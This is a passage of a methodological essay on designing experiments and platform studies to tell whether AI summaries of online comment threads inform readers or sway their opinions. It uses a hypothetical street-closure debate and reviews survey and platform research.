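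Showing that A and B are equally accurate is difficult. Most existing experiments can't do it, usually because the researchers wanted to test something else. Wang and colleagues reversed the judgements in Amazon's real summaries, so that a camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other. At most one version can match what the customers wrote. The car accident experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno compared a misleading summary with an accurate one, so it measured the effect of an error.

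The search experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to measuring how the choice between two good summaries affects readers' attitudes, because both of its summaries drew on the same search results. But each summary left out one side, so the 0.76-point gap in attitudes between their readers doesn't measure that effect.

Existing methods for scoring the accuracy of summaries could help. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) uses separate 1-to-5 scores for coverage (how well a summary captures the main arguments) and faithfulness (whether the source supports its claims). The two scores overlap, because the instructions for scoring faithfulness also cover omitted arguments. Aghaebe and colleagues use scores from 0 to 10 for how completely a summary includes the important opinions, whether it gets their direction right, and whether it preserves the contrast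 between people who praise something and people who criticise it.

A defensible test would require A and B to score similarly on each of these three measures, not just in total. If A scores 9, 9 and 5 while B scores 7, 9 and 7, both total 23, but A understates the disagreement and B omits some of the opinions. Preferably, the raters would come from both sides of the issue, since a supporter of the closure may not notice that the case against it sounds weak.

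Two summaries can pass such a test and still give readers different ideas about the facts. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that telling people one thing also changes their beliefs about others. For example, telling them that a country is a democracy changes where they think it is. Similarly, a summary that opens with the pharmacy might lead readers to assume that many elderly people live near Market Street, while one that opens with the cafés might suggest a street full of tourists. Neither summary mentions the neighbourhood's population. The resulting gap in opinion is still summary-driven, since it depends on which text people read, but it isn't purely a framing effect, because the two groups now believe different things about the town. Asking readers how many people they think the closure would affect could reveal this difference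 in beliefs.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison misses any bias that A and B share. If both omit the pharmacy and their readers average 64 and 62, the 2-point difference suggests little bias, even though both averages are well above the 56 of people who read the thread.

When language models write both summaries, the two are quite likely to share biases. Alessa and colleagues tested four older models on news interviews, and all four turned neutral interviews into negative summaries about three to four times as often as into positive ones. On average, the summaries also resembled the beginning of the source slightly more than its middle or end. Even very different models could share some biases. For example, any summary based on common themes could give fake reviews the extra weight that Zhai and Ching (2026) found. Including a summary by a careful human writer would help, as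 would keeping a group that reads the whole thread.

### What would people think if they knew more?

Political scientists have another benchmark that doesn't depend on the thread. They estimate what the public would think if everyone were well informed. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) compared people's answers to policy questions in the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies with simulated "fully informed" opinions.

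The simulation uses surveys that record each person's opinions, background and score on a knowledge quiz. A statistical model estimates how opinion varies with knowledge among people of similar background. The researchers then set everyone's score to a high value in the model, keep their backgrounds the same, and calculate the new average opinion.

In a simplified version for Market Street, half the residents drive, and one in five drivers and one in five non-drivers do well on a quiz about the plan.

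| | Low score (80%) | High score (20%) | Average now | Average if all scored high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 38 | 46 | 39.6 | 46 |
| Non-drivers | 58 | 70 | 60.4 | 70 |
| Whole town | 48 | 58 | 50 | 58 |

By this standard, summary A leaves readers 4 points too favourable and summary B 4 points too unfavourable. Readers of the full thread are also 2 points off, which is quite possible if the commenters overlooked something.

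According to the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij, later work by Althaus found an average gap of 6.5 percentage points between surveyed opinion and the opinion modelled for a more knowledgeable public, and the gap was often big enough to change which side appeared to have the most support. More knowledge shifted opinion in different political directions depending on the issue. The modelled public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, for example, but more conservative on the proper limits of government activity.

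A simulation doesn't prove that people would change their minds. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and Collective Preferences*, used the same respondents to compare simulation with deliberative polling, in which people receive balanced information, discuss the issues and answer the questions again. With both methods, political awareness strongly affected individual opinions, though some of the individual changes cancelled out across the public.

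The main objections concern what counts as being informed. In *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia argues that writers on this subject tend to judge voters by their own self-serving view of what matters. In a quiz about Market Street, a traffic engineer might ask how many cars use the road, while a wheelchair user might ask how far it is from the bus stop to the pharmacy. Each quiz could give a different picture of the "informed" town.

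According to Econlib (2009), an economics site reporting on a talk, Lupia has also argued that being able to answer such questions is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence. Voters who know nothing about politicians' records may vote as if fully informed just by following their party. The site replies that every serious researcher already knows this. That may be true, but it means accepting that a quiz score is only a stand-in for understanding. A driver who doesn't know the traffic figures may still understand how the closure would affect her mornings.

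The simulation also assumes that people with low scores would think like similar people with high scores if they learned more. But residents who know the plan in detail may have studied it because they already cared about the street, and the model can adjust only for differences the survey recorded. Experiments avoid this problem by giving facts to people chosen at random. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used both surveys and experiments and found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or falling, influence political judgements in ways that measures of general knowledge don't capture. For a summary, it would therefore make more sense to test the effect of the fact about the pharmacy than to estimate the views of people who score well on general knowledge.

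People who know the same facts can still judge them differently. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, asked people whether small declines in unemployment and inflation meant that things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. When the question mentioned the party they opposed, people judged identical figures less favourably, by 5.2 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the figure and the sample. So a summary that attributes a traffic estimate to "supporters of the mayor" could change how readers judge the estimate without changing what they know about the traffic.

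The informed-opinion benchmark is still useful because it can reveal an error that the summaries share with the thread. It works best for questions with a right answer, and becomes rather arbitrary when residents agree on the facts but care about different things.

### Why a knowledge test can't separate the two

It seems easy to combine these ideas. The researchers could test everyone's knowledge after they read, then compare readers of A and B who got the same score. Since those readers know the same amount, any remaining difference in opinion would appear to come from the summary's slant.

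This doesn't work, because the summary influences who gets which score. Suppose 100 people read each summary. In each group, half follow local politics closely and rate their support for the closure at 70, while the other half pay little attention and rate theirs at 50. Neither summary changes anybody's opinion, so both groups average 60.

But summary A states the pharmacy problem plainly, while B mentions it in passing. All 50 attentive readers and 25 of the inattentive ones pass the test after reading A, but only 25 attentive readers pass after reading B.

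| | Summary A | Summary B | Apparent effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 63.3 (50 attentive, 25 inattentive) | 70 (25 attentive) | −6.7 |
| Failed the test | 50 (25 inattentive) | 56.7 (25 attentive, 50 inattentive) | −6.7 |
| Everyone | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Comparing people with equal scores makes summary A appear to reduce support for the closure by 6.7 points, although it had no effect. Passing the test after reading summary B, which was vaguer, took more attention, so only people who follow local politics passed, and those people happen to favor the closure. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but sorting them by test score made them different again. If the researchers never asked about interest in local politics, they could not detect the problem from their data.

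Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show the same problem with real data. They asked 1,182 people whether they would keep a Colorado judge in office. Some had first learned that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers adjusted for how far people felt from the judge's politics, which they had measured after giving the information, the estimated effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically significant. Among people who felt close to the judge's politics, the information appeared to raise support by 0.26 points.

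That rise is misleading. The information made the judge seem more conservative, so those who felt close to the judge after learning it were more conservative than those who felt close without it. The analysis was comparing different sorts of people. Montgomery and colleagues stress that such an error can be of any size and in either direction, so the adjusted figure isn't even a cautious estimate. They also found that the mistake is common, with 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014 adjusting for, or selecting people by, something the experiment might have affected.

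Adjusting for knowledge would also remove part of the effect being measured, even if the adjustment worked perfectly. A explains the pharmacy problem better than B does. If some readers oppose the closure for that reason, they would have thought differently after reading B, so their change belongs in the 8 points.

Researchers can still report test scores for each summary as a separate result alongside opinions. They can also adjust for what people knew before reading anything, because the summary can't have influenced that. But asking questions first may change how people respond to what follows, a risk that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A resident who has just answered a question about the pharmacy will probably look out for it in the summary.

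### Three hard cases

A summary can be true and still selective. Suppose summary A explains the pharmacy problem in two sentences and gives the cafés half a line, summary B does the reverse, and raters find both equally accurate. A woman who reads A learns about a real difficulty and turns against the closure, but she would have stayed in favour had she read B. Her change of mind reflects both understanding and the summary's influence. Understanding depends on how good her reasons are, while the summary's influence depends on whether another fair summary would have given her the same reasons with the same force. If A had left out the cafés altogether, it would be less accurate than B, and the comparison with the full thread would be a better way to measure the effect of the omission.

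Another awkward case is a summary that corrects a false comment. Suppose a popular comment claims that ambulances could not enter Market Street, although the plan exempts them. People who read the thread average 48, those who read a summary that repeats the claim average 49, and those who read one that adds the exemption average 57. Measured against the thread, the correction counts as a 9-point distortion, while repeating the falsehood counts as only 1 point. The instructions in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* would also count against the correction, since they mark any claim that the source doesn't contain. The informed-opinion benchmark is more sensible here, because whether ambulances can enter the street is a question of fact.

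A summarizer need not quietly rewrite what people said in order to correct them. It could report that several commenters worry about ambulances and then state separately that the plan exempts ambulances. Readers would learn both what the commenters believe and that they are wrong. To measure the correction's effect, researchers could test the same summary with and without that sentence. This would measure the effect of adding a fact from outside the thread, not the effect of choosing between two accounts of what is in it.

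The hardest case is a personal story. A man writes that he drives his father, who has had a stroke, to the pharmacy every Saturday, and that the walk from the nearest open road would take them half an hour. The summary turns this into "some commenters raise access for people with limited mobility". Readers of the thread average 48, and readers of the summary average 55.

When the summary dropped the story, it removed information as well as emotion, because the story showed what "limited mobility" means on an ordinary Saturday. But one vivid case can easily outweigh the interests of many people who each wrote a single dull sentence. The benchmarks don't settle whether the story should be kept. The 7-point gap in the thread comparison doesn't show which figure is better. Two summaries that both drop the story could agree exactly, and a quiz is unlikely to include a question about it.

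Readers' beliefs about the town could partly settle whether the summary improved their understanding. If the story led them to think that a thousand residents need to drive to the pharmacy, when only thirty do, the summary prevented an error. If they knew the number was about thirty and still gave those people's difficulties more weight, the gap comes from how much they cared, and no further fact about Market Street would show that 55 was the more reasonable answer.

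## What experiment would tell the two apart?

Researchers can distinguish what readers learn from how a summary's emphasis sways them by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the same thread, then measuring knowledge and opinion separately. None of the experiments described so far compares two equally accurate summaries of one thread and also tests what their readers learned. A study that did both would need seven groups, about forty threads and roughly 5,000 people. That is large, but political scientists have run bigger survey experiments.

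### Seven versions of one thread

Participants first rate their support for several proposals, including closing Market Street. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of seven groups.

| Group | What people see | Rival explanation the group helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No reading | Only the questions | People already knew the answers or already held that opinion |
| Full thread | All forty comments, in a new random order for each person | The discussion itself changed people's minds, however they heard about it |
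| Free browsing | The ordinary comment page, which they can leave at any time | The summary looks good or bad only beside careful reading that hardly anyone does |
| Summary A | An accurate summary that stresses the cafés | Any accurate summary would have had the same effect as B |
| Summary B | An equally accurate summary that stresses the pharmacy | Any accurate summary would have had the same effect as A |
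| Summary, then thread | A or B, followed by all the comments | The summary matters only to people who read nothing else |
| Random extract | A few random comments, as long in total as a summary | Any short text on the subject would have had the same effect |

The no-reading group shows how many test questions people can answer from guesswork and general knowledge, which the cannabis experiment could not measure. The extract follows a suggestion by Peters and Ziegele. Their comments averaged about 30 words, so an extract as long as a 100-word summary fits three. The computer should draw new comments for each person, because a single draw could easily be one-sided. Three comments drawn from the 32 Market Street comments that take a clear side would all be on the same side about 24% of the time.

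Half the people in the summary-then-thread group read summary A and half read summary B. If readers' opinions differ by 8 points after the summaries alone but by only 2 points after the comments, reading the thread has removed most of the difference. A few of the thread readers should get a random extract before the comments, to rule out an effect of simple repetition.

Showing everyone both summaries would let each person serve as their own comparison, but the first summary may change how people respond to the second, an effect known as carryover. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the resulting error is half the difference in average carryover between the two orders of presentation.

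Suppose people who read only A end at 62 and people who read only B end at 54, a gap of 8 points. If what people read first keeps influencing them, those who read A and then B might end at 60 instead of 54, while those who read B and then A might end at 60 instead of 62. The gap is then 8 points in the first round and zero in the second, so averaging the two rounds gives 4 points, half the true gap.

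The usual statistical test for carryover offers little protection. Liu and Zhang took real data from about 450 people and lowered one group's second answers by 0.2 scale points, and the test still detected nothing. They generally support showing people both versions if researchers have good reason to expect equal carryover in both orders and report how unequal carryover would affect the result. Expecting equal carryover would be hard to justify for two summaries of one thread, because people who read about the pharmacy in one summary will remember it when they read the other. Each participant should therefore see only one summary of any thread.

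### Finding a fair pair of summaries

For each thread, the researchers generate perhaps ten summaries of equal length, varying which concern comes first. A careful human writer adds two more, in case the models share a slant. Three supporters and three opponents of the closure then read the whole thread and score each summary from 0 to 10 for accuracy and coverage. They don't know who or what wrote each summary, or which instructions the writer had.

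The scores for four of the summaries might look like this:

| Summary | Accuracy (supporters / opponents) | Coverage (supporters / opponents) | Share of words about objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 / 9 | 8 / 8 | 35% |
| 2 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 9 / 9 | 8 / 8 | 60% |
| 4 | 7 / 7 | 8 / 7 | 65% |

Summaries 1 and 3 make a good pair because both sides rate them equally highly and they differ clearly in emphasis. Opponents think summary 2 leaves out much of their case, and both sides find summary 4 less accurate.

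The choice of pair also determines what the experiment measures. Comparing the two accurate summaries that differ most shows how far someone could sway readers without saying anything false. If the two accurate summaries are chosen at random, the experiment measures how much opinion depends on which version the software happens to produce, which is probably closer to what website users experience.

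The experiment needs more than one thread, however carefully the researchers match the summaries. Summary B might contain an ugly phrase that puts people off the closure, and the researchers would mistake the phrase's effect for the effect of emphasis. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, point out that relying on one example casts doubt on what caused an effect, as well as on whether it would appear elsewhere.

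*Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?* is a good precedent for using many texts. The study randomly sampled 80 Associated Press articles about policy proposals and made two versions of each, one that showed which party took which position and one that hid it. It then tested the articles on 8,000 people in the United States. An experiment using forty threads with two summaries each would be similar.

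The researchers should also write down a rule for choosing the threads. Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, propose dividing the possible materials into categories and sampling from each in a way that others can reproduce. For threads, the categories could be topic, length and how evenly the commenters divide. In every thread, A should be the summary that gives more space to the proposal's supporters. If A favoured supporters in half the threads and opponents in the rest, real effects would cancel out in the average.

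*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) also argues that researchers should choose materials that help them detect other explanations for a result, not just materials that are typical. Plotting each thread's result separately serves the same purpose. If one thread out of forty produces most of the effect, its summaries may contain a mistake that the raters overlooked. But with about 30 readers per summary, the results for single threads will vary a lot by chance, so the plot should show the uncertainty around each.

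### What to ask readers

People should give their opinion right after reading, before any knowledge test, because a test question about the pharmacy would remind them of it. Averaging their answers to several opinion questions about the closure gives a steadier measure than a single question.

The knowledge test should have equal numbers of questions about points that both summaries include and points that appear only in the thread. Researchers who haven't seen the summaries should write a large set of questions from the thread, so that the questions don't favour the points the summaries stress. They can then pilot the questions on people who have read the thread and choose two equally difficult sets of six. The average scores below are invented.

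| Group | Points in both summaries (out of 6) | Points only in the thread (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No reading | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Full thread | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Summary only | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Summary, then thread | 5.0 | 3.0 |

People who read only the summary scored lower over all twelve questions than people who read only the thread, 6.5 against 7.0, although they scored higher in the middle column. People who had both scored highest overall but did slightly worse than thread-only readers on points outside the summary, which suggests that the summary drew their attention away from the rest of the thread.

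Transfer questions test whether people can apply what they have read to a new situation. For example, researchers could tell readers that the council now proposes to close the street only on Sunday mornings, when the pharmacy is shut, and ask which objection becomes weaker. A reader who only remembers the phrase "access for people with limited mobility" may struggle to answer. To measure perspective broadening, researchers should also ask readers to list the reasons on each side.

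To measure perceived opinion, the researchers ask readers what percentage of the commenters who clearly took a side supported the closure. The true answer is 56%, so an estimate of 45% is 11 percentage points too low. The researchers also ask about the whole town to see whether readers treat the commenters as typical residents, although scoring those answers would require a proper survey of the town.

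Participants also rate how sure they are of each test answer. If they are 80% sure on average but get 60% right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. Comparing this figure across groups tests for the illusion of knowing more directly than asking people how well informed they feel.

This makes the questionnaire long, but probably manageable. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) reports that moving an item earlier or later made little difference in five surveys with 15,159 people. Earlier questions could still give people hints, so the order needs care.

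Three weeks later, the researchers ask for everyone's opinion again and give them a second knowledge test. The new test should use different questions, because answering a question once helps people remember the answer. If the difference in opinion between readers of A and B has disappeared, the summaries had only a temporary influence. If knowledge has faded but the difference in opinion remains, people may have kept an impression after forgetting the reasons for it.

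### How many people?

The number depends mainly on the smallest difference worth detecting. In the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, one-sided summaries moved attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations compared with no summary. Two accurate summaries will probably differ less than that, so 0.1 is a safer target. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists. With the usual 5% significance level, the approximate formula is:

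people per group = 15.7 × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between people's opinions before and after reading. If the researchers don't ask for opinions before the reading, they set *r* to zero, and the formula gives about 250 people per group for a difference of 0.25 and 1,570 for 0.1. If *r* is 0.8, the figure for 0.1 falls to about 565, because the researchers can account for most of the variation that existed before the reading.

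However, people who are asked their opinion beforehand may notice the repeated question and try to be consistent. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared the designs in six studies and found that earlier questions tended not to change the results. In a much larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) ran six well-known experiments with and without repeated questions, on three samples totalling 13,163 people, and found that repetition made the effects about 20% smaller on average.

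In one of those experiments, some people read favourable information about genetically modified food and others read unfavourable information, which resembles a comparison of two summaries. The effect shrank by 10% to 20%, depending on the sample.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated questions for most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the shrinkage in the measured effect. In the experiments where each person saw only one version, the typical margin of error fell by 41%, about what a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers would produce. But if repetition shrinks a true difference of 0.1 to 0.08, researchers need about 880 people per group instead of 565. With that much shrinkage, asking an earlier question reduces the number of participants needed only if the correlation, *r*, is above 0.6. It might well be lower for opinions about an obscure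 planning rule, which can change from one minute to the next.

Moving the questions further apart doesn't seem to solve the problem. Jordan and colleagues found slightly more shrinkage when the questions were further apart, though their surveys were short and they did not test gaps of several days. They still suggest putting unrelated questions in between. The researchers can't realistically measure the shrinkage in their own study, because detecting a change from 0.1 to 0.08 would take more than 50,000 people in each of four groups. They would have to borrow the 20% estimate and report results with and without it.

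The experiment also needs enough threads, because emphasis may matter more in some than in others. Suppose the true gap between A and B averages 0.1 across threads, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With five threads, even a million participants would not give 80% power, since those threads might be unusual. With forty threads, about 1,100 people per summary are enough, including the allowance for shrinkage.

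### Showing that a summary had no influence

Suppose readers of the two summaries end up half a point apart on the 100-point scale, and the difference isn't statistically significant. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or its data too variable to detect one. The result alone therefore doesn't show that the choice of summary had no influence.

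An equivalence test can distinguish these possibilities. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the most common version. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then run two tests, one in each direction, to try to reject a difference at least that large. They can claim practical equivalence only if both tests reject it. This happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen limits.

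If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points. The limits should be set at 2 points either way, because repeating the opinion question may shrink the measured difference by a fifth. Limits of 2.5 points could therefore make it too easy to declare a summary harmless. The invented results below show the four possible outcomes.

| Gap between A and B, with 90% interval | Conclusion |
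|---|---|
| 0.5 (−0.6 to 1.6) | No difference large enough to matter |
| 1.2 (0.5 to 1.9) | A real difference, but too small to matter |
| 5.0 (3.9 to 6.1) | A real difference that matters |
| 0.5 (−5.3 to 6.3) | Inconclusive |

The top and bottom rows have the same estimate but intervals of different widths. The narrow interval would come from a study with about 1,230 readers of each summary, forty threads and a question about readers' opinions before they read the summary. The wide one would come from a study with 100 readers of each summary and no earlier question. According to Lakens, a study with 100 people per group has 80% power to rule out only differences larger than about 0.41 standard deviations, or 10 points here. Without an earlier question or any variation between threads, a study needs 1,713 people per group to rule out a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, slightly more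 than the 1,570 needed to detect one.

Claims of "no effect" often rest on less evidence than this. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) re-examined 135 such claims from 81 articles in leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind them failed even lenient equivalence tests.

Fitzgerald recommends surveying independent people, such as experts or those affected, about how small a difference would still matter. This prevents researchers from choosing a convenient limit after seeing their results. For Market Street, they could ask councillors, moderators and residents. Some might reject 0.1 as too generous, because that shift would move an evenly split town to 54 to 46. Halving the limit to 0.05 would require four times as many participants.

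With 0.1 as the limit, it would be reasonable to have 1,250 people read summary A and 1,250 read summary B. The no-reading, full-thread, free-browsing and extract groups could have 400 people each, and the summary-then-thread group 800, for a total of 4,900. This would give 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between readers of a summary and one of the groups of 400. Among people who also read the thread, the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.16 or more between A and B, so they might miss a small remaining influence.

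### What could go wrong

Some participants may guess what a study is about and answer the way they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by telling randomly chosen participants the purpose of the experiment. They replicated five experiments with over 12,000 people and argue that online surveys are fairly robust to demand effects. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

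A blog post called *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises the less reassuring explanation that people can't act on hints they never noticed. Inattentive people would also miss a summary's emphasis, so the same experiment could wrongly suggest that summaries have no influence. Where participants are recruited makes a big difference. Jordan and colleagues excluded people who failed at least two of six quality checks, which removed about 1% of participants recruited through Prolific but 12% of those recruited through Lucid. The summary experiment should run its checks before participants read anything, so that the summaries can't affect who passes.

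Comparing A with B reduces the risk of demand effects, because people who see one summary don't know that another exists. They may still realise that the text is supposed to change their opinion. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes creating pressure in both directions to see how much it matters. The researchers would tell some readers of each summary that they expect high support for the closure, and tell others that they expect low support. If readers of A average between 60 and 64 under the two kinds of pressure, and readers of B between 52 and 56, the true gap is probably between 4 and 12 points, and pressure alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

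Someone in the full-thread group could paste the forty comments into a chatbot and read its summary instead. Showing the comments as images would make this harder, but it would exclude people who use screen readers. The researchers can also record reading times and ask people afterwards whether they used AI, promising that the answer won't affect their pay.

The experiment also makes people read summaries that they might ignore on a website. To see how much this matters, the researchers could add A or B to the top of the free-browsing page for some participants. They should compare everyone who had A on the page with everyone who had B, including people who scrolled past, because A and B may attract different readers. If only half of the participants read the summary, an effect of 0.1 among readers becomes 0.05 across the whole group, and detecting it takes four times as many people.

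People are also more likely to abandon a long thread than a short summary. Those who finish all forty comments may care more about the street than those who give up, so their average opinion would not represent the whole group. Statistical corrections can do little without strong assumptions. If 10% of a group leave without answering, the group's true average could lie anywhere in a 10-point range on the 100-point scale, which is wider than the 8-point gap between A and B. It is better to limit dropout by telling everyone the maximum length before assigning them to groups, and by paying people to answer the final questions even if they stop reading. The follow-up will lose more people. If 70% return after three weeks, 875 readers of each summary will remain.

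Finally, the more outcomes a study measures, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. If a summary had no effect, twenty independent tests would have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant difference at the 0.05 level. The researchers should therefore name the gap in opinion between readers of A and B as the one main outcome before collecting data, and correct the other tests for multiple comparisons. Xu and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value in a set by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In one of their pairs of comparisons, this raised a *p*-value from about 0.016 to 0.033, which was still significant.

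### Giving some readers the facts

Even a clear difference in opinion between readers of A and readers of B does not show why they differ. Readers of A may have noticed different facts, or they may have weighed the same facts differently. Sorting people by their scores on a knowledge test can't settle which happened, because the summaries affect the scores. Researchers can instead give extra information to randomly chosen readers.

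Half the readers of each summary would also receive a short list of facts, such as how many residents need to drive to the pharmacy and how much trade the cafés expect to gain. They would then answer questions about the list and see corrections until they got everything right. The results might look like this:

| Average support for the closure | Summary A | Summary B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 62 | 54 | 8 |
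| With the list | 60 | 57 | 3 |

Giving everyone the same facts reduced the gap from 8 points to 3. Differences in what readers knew or assumed about the town probably explain much of that 5-point reduction. The remaining 3 points could come from emphasis, wording, or a relevant fact that the list left out.

The list has its own order and emphasis, so it may reduce the gap just by drawing attention away from the summary. A third version with an equally long list of irrelevant facts, such as the history of the street's name, would help check this. People may also quit if they have to keep answering quiz questions until they get them right, so the irrelevant list needs the same kind of quiz.

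This part of the study would need its own participants. Measuring the change from 8 to 3 means comparing two gaps, each with its own uncertainty, so for an effect of the same size, each of the four cells in the table needs twice as many people as each group in a simple comparison of two summaries. Researchers with a limited budget should first test whether A and B differ at all.

### Reading the results

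The table below shows how to interpret the main combinations of results. "Up" means summary readers know more than people who browsed freely, and "flat" means an equivalence test has ruled out a meaningful difference in knowledge. A gap in opinion counts as "near zero" only if it also passes an equivalence test.

| Knowledge | Opinion gap between A and B | Most likely interpretation | What to check next |
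|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Near zero | People learned from the summaries, and it made little difference to average opinion which one they read | Whether both groups differ from thread readers, which could mean that A and B share a slant |
| Up | Large | People learned something, but their opinions also depended on which summary they read | Whether the gap shrinks when everyone has the same facts, and whether it lasts three weeks |
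| Flat | Near zero | The summaries added little to ordinary browsing and did not pull readers apart | Whether the summaries saved time, and whether people read them properly |
| Flat | Large | The choice of summary changed opinions without a measurable gain in knowledge | Whether readers learned reasons that the test missed, using the transfer questions and their lists of reasons |
| Up or flat | Inconclusive | The study cannot show whether the choice of summary mattered | Whether more participants or more threads would narrow the interval |

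## How can the influence be measured on a live platform?

People in a paid experiment read a summary because the researchers ask them to. On a real website, readers may scroll past the summary, or read it and skip the comments, and they may see hundreds of summaries in a year. To measure any of this, researchers need data from people who use a site for their own reasons.

### What people skip

The most detailed evidence on skipping comes from search engines rather than threads. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited people in the United States who let a browser extension record their browsing for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension also removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 used Google as normal. The table shows how many links to other websites each group clicked per search,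 not counting adverts.

| | Summary left on the page | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for which Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The summaries reduced clicks by about 38%. The bottom row is a check: the extension changed nothing on those pages, so the two groups should behave alike there. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report a reduction of about 40% and say that people who saw summaries and still clicked stayed on the linked site about as long as people without summaries.

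Without an experiment, we would have only the left-hand column, which compares searches that Google chose to summarize with searches that it didn't. Here that comparison (0.38 against 0.63) happens to give nearly the right answer. The Pew figures on clicks come from a comparison of this kind. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference in clicks remained after adjusting for the length and wording of the searches. People also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

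Over several weeks, people may adapt in ways that a laboratory study of a single search would miss. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which The Washington Post randomly gave some of 37,561 readers AI answers above its ordinary search results. Readers with AI answers consumed 18% less article content per search, but they searched 29% more often, so they consumed about 6% more overall.

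The result of the same experiment depends on what counts as reading. Lee and colleagues report that AI answers gave readers more information in common, but they counted an answer as read whenever it appeared on the screen. By that measure, the most widely read topics reached 55% of readers with AI answers and 37% of readers without. When only the articles people opened are counted, the figures are 35% and 37%.

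### Before and after on Weibo

Researchers who can't run an experiment on a platform often use difference-in-differences. They measure the change over time where a feature appeared, then subtract the change over the same period where it did not. The Weibo study, *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, used this method on 2,209 hashtags with summaries and 2,728 without. It compared the tone of posts up to each hashtag's last day on the trending list with the tone of later posts.

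In the table, the average earlier post under a hashtag without a summary counts as zero.

| Hashtags | Earlier posts | Later posts | Change | Change minus that of hashtags without summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0 | 0.003 | +0.003 | – |
| Positive summary | 0.459 | 0.421 | −0.038 | −0.041 |
| Negative summary | −1.121 | −1.105 | +0.016 | +0.013 |

The last column gives the estimated effects, neither of which differs significantly from zero (standard errors 0.041 and 0.059). The results barely changed when the researchers matched hashtags on features such as popularity, or left out hashtags that had trended more than once.

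The subtraction removes the large gaps between the groups at the start, but the method still assumes that all the hashtags would have changed by the same amount without summaries. The researchers found no sign of different trends beforehand, but their check appears to have combined hashtags with positive and negative summaries, which could drift in opposite directions. A hashtag whose first posts happen to be unusually cheerful is more likely to get a positive summary, and its later posts will probably be closer to normal. The reverse applies to gloomy hashtags. Both estimates lean slightly towards the middle, as this drift would predict, so the drift could have hidden a small influence of the summaries.

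Weibo also switched on a summary only after enough users had requested one, so the hashtags with summaries were the ones people most wanted summarized. A comparison is more convincing when demand doesn't affect who gets the feature. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) uses a rule that stops Google's AI summaries from citing adult communities on Reddit. After the summaries arrived, daily comments in Reddit's other communities rose by 12% relative to the adult ones. Most of the gain was in discussions of opinions, advice and personal experience, and that part largely disappeared once Google introduced a version that people could chat with. Results like these can go out of date as soon as the product changes. Weibo's product has changed too, and by May 2025 its summaries had their own tab on the web version.

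### What an average can hide

The Weibo result is weak evidence that summaries have no influence, mainly because few people may have read them. At the time, the feature worked only in the mobile app, where the summary was collapsed. The estimates average over everyone who posted later, including people who never saw a summary.

Suppose 5% of later posters had read the summary and it had no effect on the rest. The average shift would then be 0.05 times the effect on readers. The 95% confidence interval for positive summaries runs from about −0.12 to 0.04, and dividing the upper end by 0.05 gives 0.8. The study is therefore compatible with a rise of 0.8 among people who read a positive summary, on a scale that usually runs from −2 to 2. Nobody outside Weibo knows the true share of readers, so the table shows three possibilities.

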